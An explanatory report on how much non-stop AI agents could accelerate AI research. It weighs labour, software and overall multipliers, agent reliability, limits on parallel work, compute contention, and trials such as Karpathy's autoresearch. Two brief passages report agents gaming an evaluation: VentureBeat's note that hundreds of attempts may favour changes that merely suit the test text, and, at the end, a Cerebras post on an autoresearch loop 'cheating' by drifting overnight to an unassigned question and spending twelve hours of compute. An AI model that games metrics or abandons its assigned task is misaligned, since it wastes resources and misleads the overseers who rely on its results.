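# How Much Non-Stop AI Agents Could Speed Up AI Research: The One-Time Gain and the Threefold Estimate

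## What the claim says and what it measures

AI agents are programs that use a large language model to carry out a task over many steps. They write code, run it, read the result and choose what to try next. AI companies increasingly hand these agents parts of their own research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts, says that the leading companies already use their best models to help build better ones. It also says that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The workshop participants disagreed widely about how much faster AI would then improve. One of the simplest estimates is based on the length of the working day.

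People work about 8 hours in every 24, and agents can work all 24. If an agent gets as much done in an hour as a researcher does, a project that needs 2,400 hours of work takes a researcher 300 days and an agent 100. A company that replaced each of its researchers with one such agent could therefore do the same research in a third of the calendar time. This estimate counts only the hours worked. It leaves out that agents may work faster or know more than people, that a company can run thousands of copies at once, and that agents make mistakes a competent person would not.

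The threefold figure has no single known origin. The physicist Max Tegmark raised the point about sleep in a podcast interview, Theories of Everything's *Max Tegmark*. According to an automated summary of the interview, Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark Says Physics Just Swallowed AI*, he recalled Alan Turing's and I. J. Good's warnings about machines that surpass people, then said that AI could improve at an unprecedented pace because machines lack the biological needs of the researchers they replace. The summary gives no multiple. The investor Tomasz Tunguz asked in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (2026) whether a reported threefold gain was just "an AI working 24 hours a day while a human works eight".

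### What goes into AI research

Most AI research follows a cycle of idea, code, experiment and analysis. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn faster from a different mix of text. The researcher writes the code to change the mix, trains a small model on each mix, and compares the two. If the new mix also helps larger models, the company uses it to train its next main model.

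Toner and colleagues divide this work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments to keep them from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. In practice the jobs overlap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how the company's own researchers use agents, adds writing tests to judge a model's performance and building software to try out improvements at scale. Capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and OpenAI warns that a failure at any one of them can hold up the whole loop. The threefold argument therefore requires agents to take over the scientists' work as well as the engineers'.

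Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks rather little of AI research is inspiration. In *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), he describes researchers mostly taking a system that works, enlarging some aspect of it, finding out what breaks, repairing it and then enlarging it again. Much of the rest of their work is running variations on earlier experiments. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but Clark counts these as exceptions. If this description is right, long hours of competent work matter a great deal, and an agent that runs non-stop has a real advantage. The extra hours are less useful if progress depends mainly on rare ideas, unless they also raise the chance of having one.

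The cycle has two inputs. Research labour is the thinking and engineering work, whether people or agents do it. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments, not for the final training of a model. In the argument from sleep, research labour triples and research compute stays the same.

The output is software progress, which is improvement that comes from better algorithms, data and methods. Researchers measure it by how much less computing is needed to reach the same result. If a new method needs half as much, software efficiency has doubled. Toner and colleagues note that some companies have begun to track how much computing they need to reach a fixed training loss, which is a measure of a model's errors on its training data. Effective compute is the physical computing used in a training run multiplied by the gains from software. If a company uses ten times as much physical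 computing as it did for its last model, and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has risen thirtyfold.

Growth of this kind compounds, so doubling time is a convenient measure of its pace. If software efficiency doubles every six months and progress then becomes three times as fast, efficiency doubles every two months.

### Three times what?

"Three times" can refer to labour, software progress or overall progress, which includes growth in computing power as well as software gains. The argument from sleep gives a figure only for labour. People who repeat it often mean one of the other two, but the speed-up is smaller for software progress than for labour, and smaller still for overall progress.

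A calculation by Redwood Research, a group that works on AI safety, makes the difference plain. Anthropic had published a figure of fourfold for the productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted the figure, and worked out what would follow if it were true in a strict sense, with every technical employee getting through four hours of work in each hour. The formula is

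software progress multiplier = (labour multiplier)^0.55 × (compute multiplier)^0.45

Because the exponents add up to one, a company with four times the labour and four times the research compute would make software progress four times as fast. With four times the labour and the same compute, the compute factor is 1 and the labour factor is 4^0.55, so software progress would be about 2.14 times as fast.

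Overall progress speeds up by less than software progress, because faster research does not by itself put more chips into the final training run. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. At that split, a year with three doublings of effective compute would get two from software and one from added computing power. The faster research would raise software's contribution to 4.3 doublings and leave the other at one, for a total of 5.3 and an overall speed-up of about 1.75. The same change in a company therefore yields a labour multiplier of 4, a software progress multiplier of 2.15 and an overall progress multiplier of 1.75, and someone could describe any of the three as the speed-up from AI.

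The same formula also gives the labour needed for a given speed-up. Threefold software progress would take about 7.4 times the labour, and threefold overall progress about 12.4 times. On these assumptions, a person who takes "three times" to mean that AI as a whole improves three times as fast is imagining a change that would need about four times as much labour as round-the-clock work could supply.

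Redwood Research acknowledges that the exponents are a judgement. It regards a labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible, which would put the overall speed-up from fourfold labour between 1.3 and 2.1. The order of the three multipliers is more certain than their sizes. It holds as long as experiments need compute that the extra labour does not provide and part of AI progress comes from larger training runs.

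Even the labour multiplier has more than one meaning. Redwood Research distinguishes serial acceleration, in which the existing staff do everything several times faster, from parallel acceleration, in which the company gains several times as many people of the same ability. It considers parallel acceleration much less useful at the same multiple. In research, the second experiment often depends on the result of the first. One researcher who never stops can read a result at midnight and start the next experiment by one o'clock, while two additional colleagues who keep office hours would not see that result until morning. Averaged over a day, an agent that works through the night in place of a person is closer to serial acceleration, so the argument from sleep is in this respect stronger than it appears when stated as "three times the labour".

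The distinction matters for one published number that is very close to three. OpenAI found that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, or 24.8 hours of agent time, for every 8-hour workday of human labour. Tunguz took this to be one engineer supervising three shifts of machine time, but four agents running in parallel would reach the same total in a little over six hours, within one workday. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. The figure measures total running time, regardless of when the agents ran or whether their work was useful, and OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such measures.

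Another difficulty is that people change what they do once they have agents. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes the gain on old tasks, which filled a person's typical day before AI was available, from the gain on new tasks, which fill it afterwards. The gain in the value of the work should fall somewhere between the two. Suppose a researcher used to draw two charts a week and now has an agent draw forty. Drawing forty by hand would have taken days, so the agent appears to save a lot of time, but the researcher had managed with two, and most of the other thirty-eight may be worth little. A labour multiplier that counts hours on the new tasks will therefore tend to overstate the gain in value. The simple argument avoids this problem by assuming that agents do the same research as people, only for longer.

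### The jump and what follows it

A multiplier describes the speed at one moment. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, places that moment in a longer history, which starts with people doing nearly all the work of improving AI and ends with AI doing nearly all of it. They separate five features of the change:

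- suddenness, the number of months or years that the transition takes;
- the initial speed-up, which compares the first period of AI-driven progress with the last period of human-driven progress;
- acceleration, whether AI-driven progress goes on getting faster after the transition;
- the peak growth rate;
- the plateau, the level at which physical limits stop further improvement.

The one-time gain from sleepless agents is part of the initial speed-up. It does not directly affect acceleration, which Forethought defines by the time between advances. Progress accelerates if each step of similar size, such as GPT-2 to GPT-3 or GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the one before. Suppose such steps took 24 months each under human researchers, and automation shortens the next one to 8. If the following steps take 6 months and then 4, progress is accelerating. If they take 8 months each, progress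 is faster than it was under human researchers but is not accelerating. If they take 11 months and then 15, the initial speed-up is shrinking, which happens when the difficulty of making discoveries grows faster than research effort.

All three histories begin with the same threefold speed-up, so we cannot distinguish them by the size of the jump. Longer hours cannot keep progress accelerating, because an agent that already works 24 hours a day has no more hours to add. Acceleration would have to come from a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more or better research labour, which then produces better AI. Redwood Research's multipliers are limited in the same way, because they describe progress at the instant labour increases and leave out diminishing returns to research.

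Whether anyone would see a jump depends on how suddenly agents replace people. The threefold figure compares a laboratory run by people with one run by agents, and leaves out the years in between. Suppose that agents take over tasks that fill half of a researcher's time, and finish them in a third of the time. The whole job then takes two thirds as long, a speed-up of 1.5. If agents take over nine tenths of the work, the speed-up is 2.5. This pattern is known as Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that nobody has sped up come to determine the pace of the whole. Toner and colleagues describe one possible future in which the pattern persists and full automation never arrives, because agents write the code and run the experiments but people remain the only source of new research programmes. In another, human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that agents cannot yet do. In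 either case, AI research might speed up considerably without ever making the complete switch from people to agents that the argument describes.

A gradual transition also changes the baseline. Redwood Research measures labour acceleration against a company with no AI assistance, or with only the AI of 2020. Forethought measures the initial speed-up against the last period in which people drove progress. By then, those people would have had capable agents for years, including some that ran overnight. The baseline would already include part of the threefold gain, so full automation would bring less than a threefold gain even if the arithmetic about hours were exactly right.

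## How many more hours of useful work agents supply

The threefold figure comes from dividing the 24 hours an agent can work in a day by a person's 8. Over a 168-hour week, the ratio is still 3 for someone who works 8 hours on all seven days, or 56 hours in total. It rises to about 3.4 for a 50-hour week and 4.2 for a 40-hour week. Six weeks of holiday a year would raise the last figure to about 4.8. The threefold figure therefore understates the difference in hours for most people.

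For a researcher who works 80 hours a week, the ratio falls to 2.1. People also spend part of the working day in meetings and solve some problems away from their desks, while agents lose time to outages and to waiting for permission or for a free machine. Some of these corrections raise the ratio and others lower it, so three is a fair round number for the hours alone. Most of the uncertainty is about how much useful work an agent does in those hours.

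### A longer day or a larger staff

A company could also triple its research hours by hiring two more people for each one it has. Suppose a project has 30 steps, each of which takes 8 hours and depends on the result of the step before. One researcher finishes in 30 days and an agent in 10. Three researchers cannot finish in 10 days, because nobody can begin a step until the previous one is done. They can take on three separate projects and finish all of them on day 30. An agent that did the same three projects one after another would also finish the last on day 30, but it would finish the first on day 10 and the second on day 20, and each project could build on the one before. The advantage of serial over parallel acceleration is that the same total work produces results sooner.

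The example leaves out the time that experiments take to run. Suppose each step consists of 8 hours of work followed by a one-hour run on the company's computers. A researcher who starts the run at 5 p.m. has a result by 6 p.m. but does not act on it until 9 a.m. the next day, so each step takes 24 hours. An agent needs 9 hours, which makes it about 2.7 times as fast. If the run takes 16 hours instead, it ends just as the researcher returns at 9 a.m., so the researcher and the agent both need 24 hours per step. The serial gain is therefore close to threefold only for work with short experiments or none. This comparison does not include any gain from agents leaving fewer computers idle.

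### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday is close to the threefold estimate in the argument from sleep, but this is probably a coincidence. OpenAI found that before June 2026, agents across its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The ratio therefore more than tripled in about ten weeks, and the length of a day does not limit it to three. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of the researchers' agent use, at OpenAI's public prices, has recently doubled about once a month.

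The total includes subagents, which other agents start to handle part of a task, as Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI gives four or more agents at once only as an example of heavy parallel use, whereas Tunguz writes that the typical researcher ran four in parallel. OpenAI's count records each researcher's peak for the day, including subagents, so someone could reach four for a few minutes and run a single agent for the rest of the day.

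Researchers' use of agents is very uneven. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices outside developers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI separately reported that the heaviest 1% of agent users among its staff were using more than 60 agent-hours a day by June. If hours are as unequal as spending, a minority of researchers accounts for much of the average of 24.8 agent-hours, and the typical researcher uses considerably fewer.

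Spending is a poor guide to hours because a newer model may cost more per hour. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending stayed near $150 from June into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the fourfold rise could reflect a more expensive agent, or one that people trusted with larger jobs.

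OpenAI's staff also have little reason to economise. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, notes that the company sets no limit on how much AI its employees use. It found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. People who pay nothing for an extra agent-hour will start agents on work of little value, so counting agent-hours at OpenAI probably overstates useful labour more than it would at a company that rationed them.

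The value of an agent's hours also depends on the kind of work it does. In January the agents at OpenAI mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of that, along with more technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. Agents that run all night are useful for monitoring, because a run that crashes at two in the morning can waste the rest of the night if nobody notices. But an hour spent watching a healthy run is worth much less than an hour spent designing the next experiment, even though both count equally towards runtime.

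It is clearer that agents save time on technical help. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. OpenAI says that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, apparently without moving to another human-run channel. An agent that can repair an experiment at midnight saves the researcher from waiting until morning and frees the colleague who would have helped.

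### Work lost to mistakes

Agents that run unattended sometimes go wrong, and the hours after the mistake may produce nothing of use. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but that over half of the successful tasks in the range of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once. Tunguz converts this into a discount on the night's work. If a supervised 8-hour day yields its full value and a fraction y of the 16 overnight hours is useful, then

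labour multiplier = (8 + 16y) / 8 = 1 + 2y

If y is one half, the 16 unsupervised hours outside an 8-hour workday add 8 useful hours, so the gain is twofold instead of threefold. For someone who works 40 hours a week, the other 128 hours add 64 useful ones, and the gain is 2.6-fold instead of 4.2-fold.

The formula counts daytime hours in full because a person is there to correct mistakes. In the original argument, agents replace researchers, so nobody would be there to correct mistakes during the day either. At half yield around the clock, an agent would do 12 hours of useful work a day, only 1.5 times as much as the researcher it replaced. A threefold gain from full replacement requires agents that seldom need help, and OpenAI's agents in mid-2026 still needed it too often.

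Tunguz's figure of one half is a guess, and OpenAI's statistic does not quite support it. The statistic covers only tasks that succeeded, so it leaves out those that failed with or without help. It also counts a one-line correction the same as an hour of repairs. A simple model gives a better idea of how much work is lost when agents have to wait for help. Suppose agents work at a human pace and run into trouble at a steady rate, so that half of six-hour tasks finish without help. An agent left alone for 16 hours on one long task would then do a little over seven hours of work, on average, before it had to wait for a person. The multiplier would be about 1.9, close to Tunguz's result. An agent that worked twice as fast would do only about 8.4 hours' worth of work, because it would reach the first obstacle sooner and then wait longer.

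A company can reduce the loss by giving each agent several unrelated tasks, so it can switch when it gets stuck on one. This keeps the agent busy overnight, but the blocked project still waits until morning. The recovered hours no longer keep a single project moving without a break, which was their advantage over extra staff.

Supervision also takes human time. If a researcher spent ten minutes checking each hour of agent work, checking 24.8 hours of it would take more than four hours, about half the working day. Johnston and colleagues cite research by Mert Demirer and others, who found that large gains on individual tasks only partly carry over to finished output, because people later in the process remain a bottleneck.

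### More copies and faster thinking

A company can run many copies of an agent at once, as well as running each one non-stop. Forethought argues that, shortly after AI research is fully automated, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. That increase would be much larger than the threefold gain from working non-stop. But the copies work in parallel, and each additional copy adds less than the one before.

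Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the loss arises because making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing, unlike building a second copy of the same car. Extra researchers, human or AI, therefore help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks that they can do at the same time, and then combine the results.

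Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, thinks that standard models of economic growth miss this. They allow for diminishing returns, so that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, but they set no ceiling. With enough researchers, technology in these models can advance as fast as anyone likes. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that wants to raise its productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, the factory will not have doubled its productivity ten minutes later. Someone has to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell therefore proposes that

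effective research input = the smaller of (research input available) and (research input that can usefully work in parallel)

The second quantity depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and recombining work. One example is software that lets a team of agents cooperate on one project. Adding agents speeds up research until their number reaches the ceiling, after which more agents add nothing until the technology improves.

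In AI research the ceiling has two main causes. The first is the serial depth of experiments, meaning that parts of a training run must wait for the results of earlier parts. More chips allow more runs side by side, but shortening a single run takes a technical advance such as faster chips. The second is coordination, because a million agents are useful only if they can form different plans, learn from each other's results and spread themselves across promising directions.

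New copies of an agent can start with everything that existing copies know about a project, and they can share code and experiment logs without months of training. For this reason, Trammell expects that the change from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, the physicist who argued with him about it for decades. Today's copies are much less varied than a human team, though developers may eventually be able to make them more varied than one.

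After the jump, further acceleration depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research input, the usual forecasts of rapid acceleration are unaffected. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than technology as a whole, it would still permit an explosive acceleration, though a slower one. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Researchers have barely studied which case is closest to the truth. Trammell proposes giving the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to increasingly large teams of agents and seeing at what size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

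Recent hiring gives a rough idea of how far the gain from extra parallel work falls below the ceiling. By one estimate, staff numbers at AI companies have tripled each year, but strong candidates are limited and newcomers take time to become useful. The estimate therefore counts tripling the staff as equivalent to doubling it with people of equal quality. Because the added people work in parallel, that doubling is worth only as much as the original staff working about 1.3 times as fast. The discounts for quality and for parallel work are both guesses.

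Copies of an agent would avoid the first discount, because the hundredth copy is as able as the first and needs no training. The second discount would still apply. If doubling the number of equally able workers speeds up research by a factor of 1.3, tripling it gives a factor of about 1.5, and matching a threefold speed-up would take about 18 times as many workers. A hundred times as many workers would give a factor of about 5.7, unless the speed-up reached Trammell's ceiling first. On these figures, sleepless work is valuable while agents are scarce, but the number of copies matters more once a company can run dozens for each researcher it had.

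Agents may also think faster than people. If an agent works four times as fast as a researcher and never stops, it supplies twelve times the labour in a day. The speed-up for a chain of experiments is smaller, because thinking faster does not shorten the runs. In the earlier example, with 8 hours of work and a one-hour run, the faster agent finishes each step in 3 hours instead of the researcher's 24, so it is 8 times as fast. With a 16-hour run, it needs 18 hours and is only 1.3 times as fast. Speed helps most with coding, theoretical work and small experiments, and an agent that can choose its own methods would presumably shift towards that work.

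### Whether an agent-hour is worth a human hour

All of these multiples assume that an agent does as much in an hour as a researcher does. In practice, the comparison varies widely with the task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that in results OpenAI published in November 2026, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Similarly, Epoch AI's overview page, *AI adoption and use*, says that in an October 2026 test on tasks from the group's own work, the best models were reliable on well-defined tasks but failed on the more open-ended parts.

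A single average across such tasks would mean little. If an agent can do the work of two researchers at monitoring but only a quarter of one at difficult engineering, the value of its overnight work depends on which tasks the company gives it. Published successes are also an unreliable guide. METR (2026) warns that the size of AI's contributions relative to human effort is difficult to judge, and that reports are biased towards successes.

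One way around this problem is to measure finished work instead of runtime. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, focusing on 41 core contributors who work with agents. For each accepted change, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make it without AI. Epoch AI then added up the estimated hours for each contributor on each day. In the second quarter of 2026, the total was at least 24 hours on 8% of these contributor-days, up from 2% a year earlier.

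For someone who works eight hours a day, a threefold labour multiplier would mean producing 24 hours' worth of work. These engineers reached that on about one day in twelve. On three days in four they produced less than 12 hours' worth, which is 1.5 times a normal day. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. The estimates are rough, and for a typical change the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest.

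Other features of the data could make the engineers look less productive than they were. The count covers only one project, so it misses their other work that day. It also stops in mid-June, before the steep rise in OpenAI's spending on agents. Even so, the results suggest that threefold increases in accepted work happened only occasionally in the spring of 2026, among people with unusually good access to agents.

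Agents may also be worse than people at learning on the job. A researcher who spends six months on a problem gets better at it. A language model can keep notes and reread them, but some sceptics argue that current models learn deep skills only when a company trains a new version, which takes considerable time even if agents do all the work. If so, an agent doesn't become more skilled between versions, even if it runs day and night. Automated research could then be very fast on problems that existing skills can solve, but no faster than human research on problems that require a long series of new skills, because agents would have to wait for new versions to learn them.

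One reply is that agents with this weakness would not have fully automated AI research. They might do 98% of it and leave people to find fundamentally new methods. On this view, agents that could do everything current methods require would also have to be reasonably good at finding significant advances, and could use that ability to overcome the weakness. The sceptics answer that agents could fully automate the research and still learn slowly. They could do every part of the job, including inventing new methods, but need a new model version each time the work required a skill they lacked.

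Training on shared records can partly substitute for individual learning by copies of an AI agent. A human researcher hears about only some of the experiments colleagues run, but a company could train its next model on the records of all of them. That model might then have better judgement than any one person, even if it needed many more examples to acquire it.

The disagreement matters much more for research programmes that last for years than for a task that takes a day, which an agent can finish with the skills it already has. An agent that equals a researcher in the first week could be well behind by the sixth month, when the researcher has learned from every failed experiment and the agent has only its notes. The agent would still work three times as many hours as the researcher, but each hour would be worth less than at the start, until a new version of the agent caught up.

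## Whether agents make better use of research computers

An agent that works through the night can act on a result as soon as a run ends, instead of leaving it until morning. This can save a lot of time even when there is little work to do between runs.

### A five-hour experiment

Suppose each run takes 5 hours, and reading the result and setting up the next run takes another hour. A researcher works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, and always has a machine available. The researcher reads the latest result at 9 a.m., starts a run at 10 a.m., reads its result at 3 p.m. and starts a second run at 4 p.m. That run ends at 9 p.m., and the machine is idle until 10 a.m. the next workday. The researcher completes two cycles a day, or 10 a week. An agent working non-stop completes a cycle every 6 hours, or 28 a week, which is 2.8 times as many.

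Other run lengths give quite different ratios, even with the same hour of work between runs:

| Length of run | Researcher's cycles per week | Agent's cycles per week | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 84 | 4.2 |
| 5 hours | 10 | 28 | 2.8 |
| 7 hours | 5 | 21 | 4.2 |
| 15 hours | 5 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 23 hours | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |

These ratios measure completed experiments on one project, not progress, and they depend on when a run ends. A 7-hour run that starts at 10 a.m. finishes just as the researcher goes home, which is the worst time. A 23-hour run finishes just as the researcher comes back, so the agent's only advantage is working through the weekend. For a run that lasts several weeks, losing a night at the end hardly matters.

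The machine also runs for more of the week under the agent, 140 of 168 hours (83%) compared with 50 hours (30%) under the researcher. But the researcher could fill the idle hours without an agent by queuing runs for other projects before going home. The machine would then run all night, while the first project still waited until nine in the morning for the researcher's decision. Machine use is therefore a poor measure of how fast any one project moves.

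Agents might also learn more from each experiment by writing fewer bugs, stopping hopeless runs early or designing better tests. Little of this gain would come from working at night, although an agent could notice at 3 a.m. that a run is failing. The gain would matter most to a company whose computers are already fully used.

### Agents that run experiments for weeks

*Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that plans an experiment, writes the code, trains a model, analyzes the result and starts again. Training takes up 90–99% of the clock time in a typical cycle. Planning, coding and analysis together take 20 to 40 minutes, compared with 6 to 8 hours for training. Because the language model isn't needed during training, the system leaves it switched off, and a simple program checks every 15 minutes that the run is still going.

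Faster thinking saves almost no time when a run takes much longer than the work it requires. If an 8-hour run needs half an hour of work, doing that work twice as fast shortens the cycle by 3%. If the cycle also includes a 12-hour overnight wait, removing the wait would shorten it by more than half.

Zhang ran the system on four projects for over 30 days. It completed more than 500 cycles, typically two to four experiments a day on each project, and people gave it new directions only once every three to five days. That rate is 14 to 28 experiments a week per project, compared with the 10 the researcher manages in the five-hour example. In the most successful project, the agent improved on its starting point by 52% over more than 200 experiments, although most of the gain came in the first 50. Nobody worked on the same projects by hand for comparison, so it is unclear whether the extra cycles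 took the agent further than a person would have got.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known trial of non-stop experimentation is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in March 2026. An agent edits a single file, which contains a small language model and its training code. It trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, the type of chip that most AI research uses, then measures how well the model predicts text that was not in its training data. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it undoes the edit and tries something else. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. A person writes the instructions, and the agent may not change the data or the scoring.

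Karpathy had been running much the same loop by hand. His *nanochat* (2025), the larger project that autoresearch comes from, recommends changing the code, training a 12-layer model for about five minutes and checking whether the change helped. The agent took over a routine that already worked and ran it without breaks.

The agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run, according to VentureBeat. Karpathy then left it working on a 12-layer model for two days, and it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. He applied those changes to a 24-layer model and measured how long eight GPUs needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%.

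The agent's 11% improvement was about twice the gain from either of Karpathy's two previous improvements, but well short of the 27% from a new dataset that another contributor had discovered. nanochat's *Leaderboard* starts at 3.04 hours on 29 January 2026. Karpathy cut the time to 2.91 hours by switching to less precise but faster arithmetic, and then to 2.76 by using larger batches of training text. The new dataset brought it down to 2.02 on 3 March. In the published version of autoresearch, an agent could not have found that dataset, because the data are outside the file it may edit.

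The changes might not have worked on a larger model. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that the project's batch size, which suited a 12-layer model, was too small for a 26-layer one. VentureBeat also reports a worry among the project's users that hundreds of attempts to improve one score will favour changes that merely suit the test text. The successful transfer partly addresses this worry, because the 20 improvements would probably not have sped up a different model by 11% if most of them had merely suited the test text.

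The size of the experiments is a bigger limitation. Seven hundred five-minute runs fit into a couple of days, but 700 five-hour runs, one after another with an hour between them, would take 175 days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy acknowledged the work is much more complex at the scale of a leading company. The file in autoresearch has 630 lines, while the training code of a frontier model is far longer. Karpathy nevertheless called the remaining work "just engineering", and expects companies to have swarms of agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas at increasingly large scales.

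Critics pointed out that researchers have long had programs that search for good settings automatically. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares such programs with agents on the autoresearch task. Each method had 24 hours of training time, and the researchers repeated every trial three times. The best older program found settings about as good as those of an agent running on a mid-sized open model, about four times as fast. With Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, the agent scored 0.9770, against 0.9768 for the best older program. Lower scores are better, but this difference is much smaller than the variation between repeats. A combination of Opus 4.6 and an older program scored best, at 0.9739.

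This weakens the argument from idle time. A researcher who starts one of these programs before going home keeps the machine busy overnight, and the program will choose dozens of experiments by morning. Unlike these programs, an agent can change things that nobody listed in advance. In a second round of autoresearch, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project. It tried new components for the model as well as new settings, and some of them helped cut the training time from 1.80 hours to 1.65.

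### When the machines are already full

Most of these trials gave an agent its own machine. AI companies, however, have many more experiments than they can run, and their clusters may already be in use day and night, which would leave no idle hours for agents to fill.

In the five-hour example, a shared machine with a long queue completes about 33 runs a week, whoever submits them. If one project gets an agent, that project can rejoin the queue at 2 a.m. instead of the next morning, so it moves faster and the others move more slowly. If every project gets an agent, each rejoins the queue as soon as its run ends, but the machine still completes about 33 runs a week. The projects wait longer for the machine instead of waiting for a researcher.

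A company could still benefit by running fewer projects at a time. Two agents taking turns on the machine could each complete about 16 runs a week, with each run building on the last, while a researcher could complete no more than 10 even if the machine were always free. Total output would not rise, but the company would finish important projects sooner by dropping or delaying others.

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its staff could run the Astra model, for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to training experiments on models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers assigned more GPUs to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. This quick reassignment is what one would expect if experiments are always waiting for chips. It does not prove that the chips were fully used, because a GPU can stay assigned to a project after a run crashes,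 until someone notices. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record that month, but the company's computing power had grown significantly too, so the record does not show that agents got more experiments out of the same machines.

Agents also need computing power, and the amount varies enormously. Zhang's system used about 8 cents' worth of language model a day. SkyPilot's *Scaling Autoresearch*, from the makers of a tool for running jobs on cloud computers, reports that the agent cost $9 for a night in which the experiments cost about $260. The median OpenAI researcher's use is much higher, at $600 a day. At $3 an hour for each GPU, the price Karpathy gives for nanochat, that would rent eight GPUs around the clock. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users use up to $23,000 a day, which would rent about 320 GPUs. Both conversions probably overstate what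 OpenAI gives up, because the dollar amounts are based on what outside customers pay. But if agents and experiments compete for the same chips, heavy use of agents leaves fewer chips for experiments.

The SkyPilot trial also shows that an agent can get results sooner by using more computing power. With 16 GPUs, it submitted about 910 experiments in 8 hours and reached a result that SkyPilot estimates would have taken a single GPU about 72 hours. The agent was nine times as fast, but it used 128 GPU-hours instead of 72. A company with spare machines might accept that, but on a full cluster the extra 56 GPU-hours would have to come from someone else's experiments.

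### Getting more from each experiment

Even on a full cluster, agents could raise output by choosing and running experiments better. Suppose half of a company's runs are failures that an attentive observer could recognise a quarter of the way through. If agents stopped them then, the average run would use 62.5% as much computing, and the same machines could complete 1.6 times as many runs. In Redwood Research's formula, this is equivalent to 1.6 times the research compute and would by itself make software progress about 1.24 times as fast. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people already stop many failing runs and simple programs can stop others.

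There is some evidence that agents avoid wasted runs. Zhang's system had to test each experiment for a couple of training steps before launching it. This caught faults in 18% of planned experiments, and fewer than 3% of the remaining runs crashed. Typical faults were missing code and mismatched dimensions, which would probably have stopped a run within minutes. On a shared cluster, the next job would then have used the machine, but a researcher working alone might have lost the whole night. Catching these faults therefore saves much more researcher time than machine time.

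More capable models also seem to make fewer mistakes of this kind. In the trials by Ferreira and colleagues, 19% of experiments ran out of memory when a very small model edited the code, and 5% did when Opus 4.6 edited it. Random search, which doesn't adjust after earlier failures, ran out of memory 56% of the time.

Choosing what to test is harder. SkyPilot's agent made three quarters of its progress in roughly the first 200 experiments, by adjusting standard settings. In the last 200 it gained less than 0.0001 per experiment, because it was still trying combinations of settings when, SkyPilot says, further gains needed new ideas or longer runs. Red Hat (2026), a software company, repeated autoresearch and got a 2.3% better score from 198 unattended experiments, of which the agent kept 29. Both agents kept their machines busy, but busy machines don't always produce useful results. *How to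 stop your autoresearch loop from cheating*, a post by the chip maker Cerebras, describes an agent that was supposed to reduce memory use but drifted to a different question overnight and used twelve hours of computing on it.

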